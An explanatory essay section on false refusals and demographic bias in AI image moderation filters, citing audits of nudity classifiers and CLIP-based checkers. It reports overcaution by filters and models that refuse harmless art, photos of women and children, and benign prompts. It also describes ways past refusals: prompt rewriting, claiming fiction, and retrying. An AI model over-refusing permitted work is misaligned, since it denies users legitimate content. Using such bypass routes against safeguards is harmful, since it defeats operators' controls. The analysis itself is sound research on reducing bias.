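Art is particularly hard for nudity filters because a painted nude does contain nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three image classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored. The study also used 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures.

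| Classifier | Censored artworks flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It flags nudity less often in general and is no better at recognising art. The censored works are a difficult sample because a platform had already rejected each one, so the WikiArt figures are probably closer to what a typical painter would experience.

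Riccio and colleagues count all artistic nudity as safe. The operator of a children's app could reasonably disagree, and a better classifier could not resolve that disagreement because it is about policy.

### Who is in the picture

Filters can also make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three "not safe for work" (NSFW) filters on photographs that they treated as safe, so every flag counted as a mistake. One filter was an ordinary image network. The other two, a small trained classifier from LAION and Stable Diffusion's checker, use CLIP embeddings.

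The researchers used 11,106 web photographs from Google Conceptual Captions and 11,628 pictures of everyday scenes from MSCOCO. Annotators had recorded the perceived gender and skin tone of the people in both sets, and also their age in the web photographs. The table gives false refusal rates.

| People shown | Image network | CLIP classifier | Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, web | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
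| Men, web | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Women, everyday scenes | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Men, everyday scenes | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Lighter skin, web | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin, web | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14, web | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29, web | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64, web | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Aged 65 or over, web | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

The CLIP classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men in the web photographs and six times as often in everyday scenes. But it flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so an operator who tested it only on landscapes and buildings would have seen almost no harmless pictures flagged.

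To find out why, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and measured how the score changed. Faces, especially women's faces, affected the CLIP classifier's score most. In one picture it relied on a woman's face even though a man beside her was showing much more skin. Stable Diffusion's checker relied less on faces and more on objects, such as sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The researchers suspected that some of the checker's hidden concepts describe things with similar shapes, which fits the sexual terms that Rando and colleagues had recovered.

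The audit did not match the photographs for clothing or pose. If the web photographs of women showed more skin, that could explain part of the gap. It may explain most of the gap for Stable Diffusion's checker, which treated women and men almost identically in everyday scenes. This explanation is less convincing for the CLIP classifier, because that filter relied heavily on faces. The results for skin tone and old age are also less certain, because only 1,048 web photographs showed people with darker skin and only 223 showed people over 65.

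Leu and colleagues could not fully explain why pictures of children were flagged so often, though many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. The special-care rule in Stable Diffusion's checker probably contributes to that checker's high rate, because it lowers the other thresholds when a picture seems to show a child.

A newer audit found no consistent direction of bias. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, used the same collection of web photographs to compare similarity-based filters with vision-language models that explain their decisions in writing. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. An operator therefore has to test its own filter for bias rather than rely on an earlier audit.

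Characteristics other than gender and age also matter. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that at least one generator moderated requests for plain portraits of an obese person, a person with severe acne and a person with mental health issues. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) found that the words associated with rejection when queer artists used DALL-E 3 included "body", "fingers", "erotic" and "cop", but not "officer". The paper says this was not a full audit, and such correlations don't show which rejected prompts were harmless.

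### How associations shift a score

CLIP's embeddings reflect which pictures and words tend to appear together on the internet. If pictures of women appear with sexual text more often than pictures of men do, training moves the embeddings of pictures of women closer to those of sexual words. Cosine similarity can't separate this association from what a picture shows.

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a search for images whose CLIP embeddings matched a given phrase. Some harmless phrases, including the names of celebrities, produced images that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged. This helps explain how the checker could block a politician in a swimsuit but not other people dressed the same way.

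A similarity threshold can also affect groups unequally when it isn't used to detect unwanted content. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a filter that uses CLIP to select training data discarded material linked to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates.

The group most affected depends on the concept. The nudity filters in Leu and colleagues' audit flagged people with lighter skin more often. But *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a test by CLIP's developers in which about 14% of pictures of Black people received a label from a group that included "animal" and "criminal". A crime filter could therefore affect different people than a nudity filter, so an operator should check each reference vector separately.

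Even a small association can matter because the harmless pictures that are refused are those with the highest scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the filter refuses 1% of harmless pictures. At the same threshold, it refuses 3.4% of harmless pictures in a group whose scores are half a standard deviation higher, and 9.2% in a group whose scores are one standard deviation higher. By the same calculation, the gap between women and men in the web photographs corresponds to about 1.6 standard deviations for the CLIP classifier and 0.14 for Stable Diffusion's checker.

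### Giving the filter harmless examples

One remedy is to give the filter examples of what it should allow. Latent Guard trains on harmless versions of unwanted prompts, and CALM pairs each unsafe phrase with a harmless one. Riccio and colleagues tried a similar idea for art by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with five phrases for pornography and five for artistic nudity.

This method wrongly flagged 15.3% of the censored artworks and 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, fewer than any of the three classifiers did. It detected 82.8% of the pornography, more than Private Detector but clearly less than the other two.

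The method needs no new training. All ten phrases vote, and if each vote counts in proportion to its cosine similarity, the filter flags a picture z when

cos(z, u₁) + … + cos(z, u₅) > cos(z, b₁) + … + cos(z, b₅)

where the u's are the phrases for pornography and the b's are those for art. With all phrase vectors scaled to length 1, this is the same as using the single reference vector (u₁ + … + u₅) − (b₁ + … + b₅) with a threshold of 0. An operator can thus add the harmless side by changing the stored vector, without making the check slower.

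Retraining on art worked less well. Riccio and colleagues trained the three classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography, and their accuracy on new pictures from those sources rose above 95%. But all three still flagged about 40% of the censored artworks, and Private Detector's rate roughly doubled. The harmless training examples have to resemble the images the filter will check, and two thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, which may look more like pornography than most paintings on WikiArt do.

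Developers of language models face the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make a model refuse a harmless question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models on 18 types of harmless prompt that seem dangerous, including figures of speech, historical discussion and satire. Developers of image filters could use these types to look for gaps in their own examples.

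### Moving the threshold or rewriting the prompt

An operator can also set the threshold using harmless prompts from near the boundary instead of everyday ones. But if the scores of Park and colleagues' classifier follow bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until it flags only 5% of neighbouring terms would lower its detection rate from 94.5% to about 71%. This approach makes more sense for a specialised service, such as one for medical illustrators, or after better training has separated the scores of neighbouring terms from those of unwanted ones.

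Cheng and colleagues instead had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, and that of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%. FLUX1.1 Pro still refused 46%. However, people judged that only 44% of these rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66% for sexual content, so many of the images would not have shown what the user asked for.

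### Explanations and appeals

A user can correct a misunderstanding more easily if the system names the concept it matched. Latent Guard can do this, whereas Stable Diffusion's checker returns only a yes or no. The testers in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* got past some refusals of their harmless prompts by stating that the content was fictional, and past others by trying again. If the same request can pass on a second attempt, its refusal is weak evidence that it is harmful.

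Zawadzka and Głomb found that models that give written reasons for their decisions are more transparent but not consistently less biased. Naming the concept that triggered a refusal also helps people who want to evade the filter, so giving a broad category such as "violence" may be a better compromise than giving the exact phrase and score.

*TIDIER* describes a system that rewrites prompts and alters pictures to remove hateful content. It warns that suppressing too much can harm the groups a filter is meant to protect, and recommends keeping human oversight and telling users when the system has intervened.

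Letting users appeal to a human reviewer could correct mistakes that depend on context, but there is little evidence on how often it would. A reviewer can consider an artist's explanation or a hospital's purpose, neither of which appears in an embedding. Appeals take time, so they suit a blocked exhibition poster better than a picture someone wanted for a chat.

Successful appeals would also give an operator examples for training and calibration. Riccio and colleagues could study the 143 censored artworks only because artists had given them to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against online censorship. An operator could build a similar collection from its own users' appeals, but it would lack requests from users who gave up after the first refusal.
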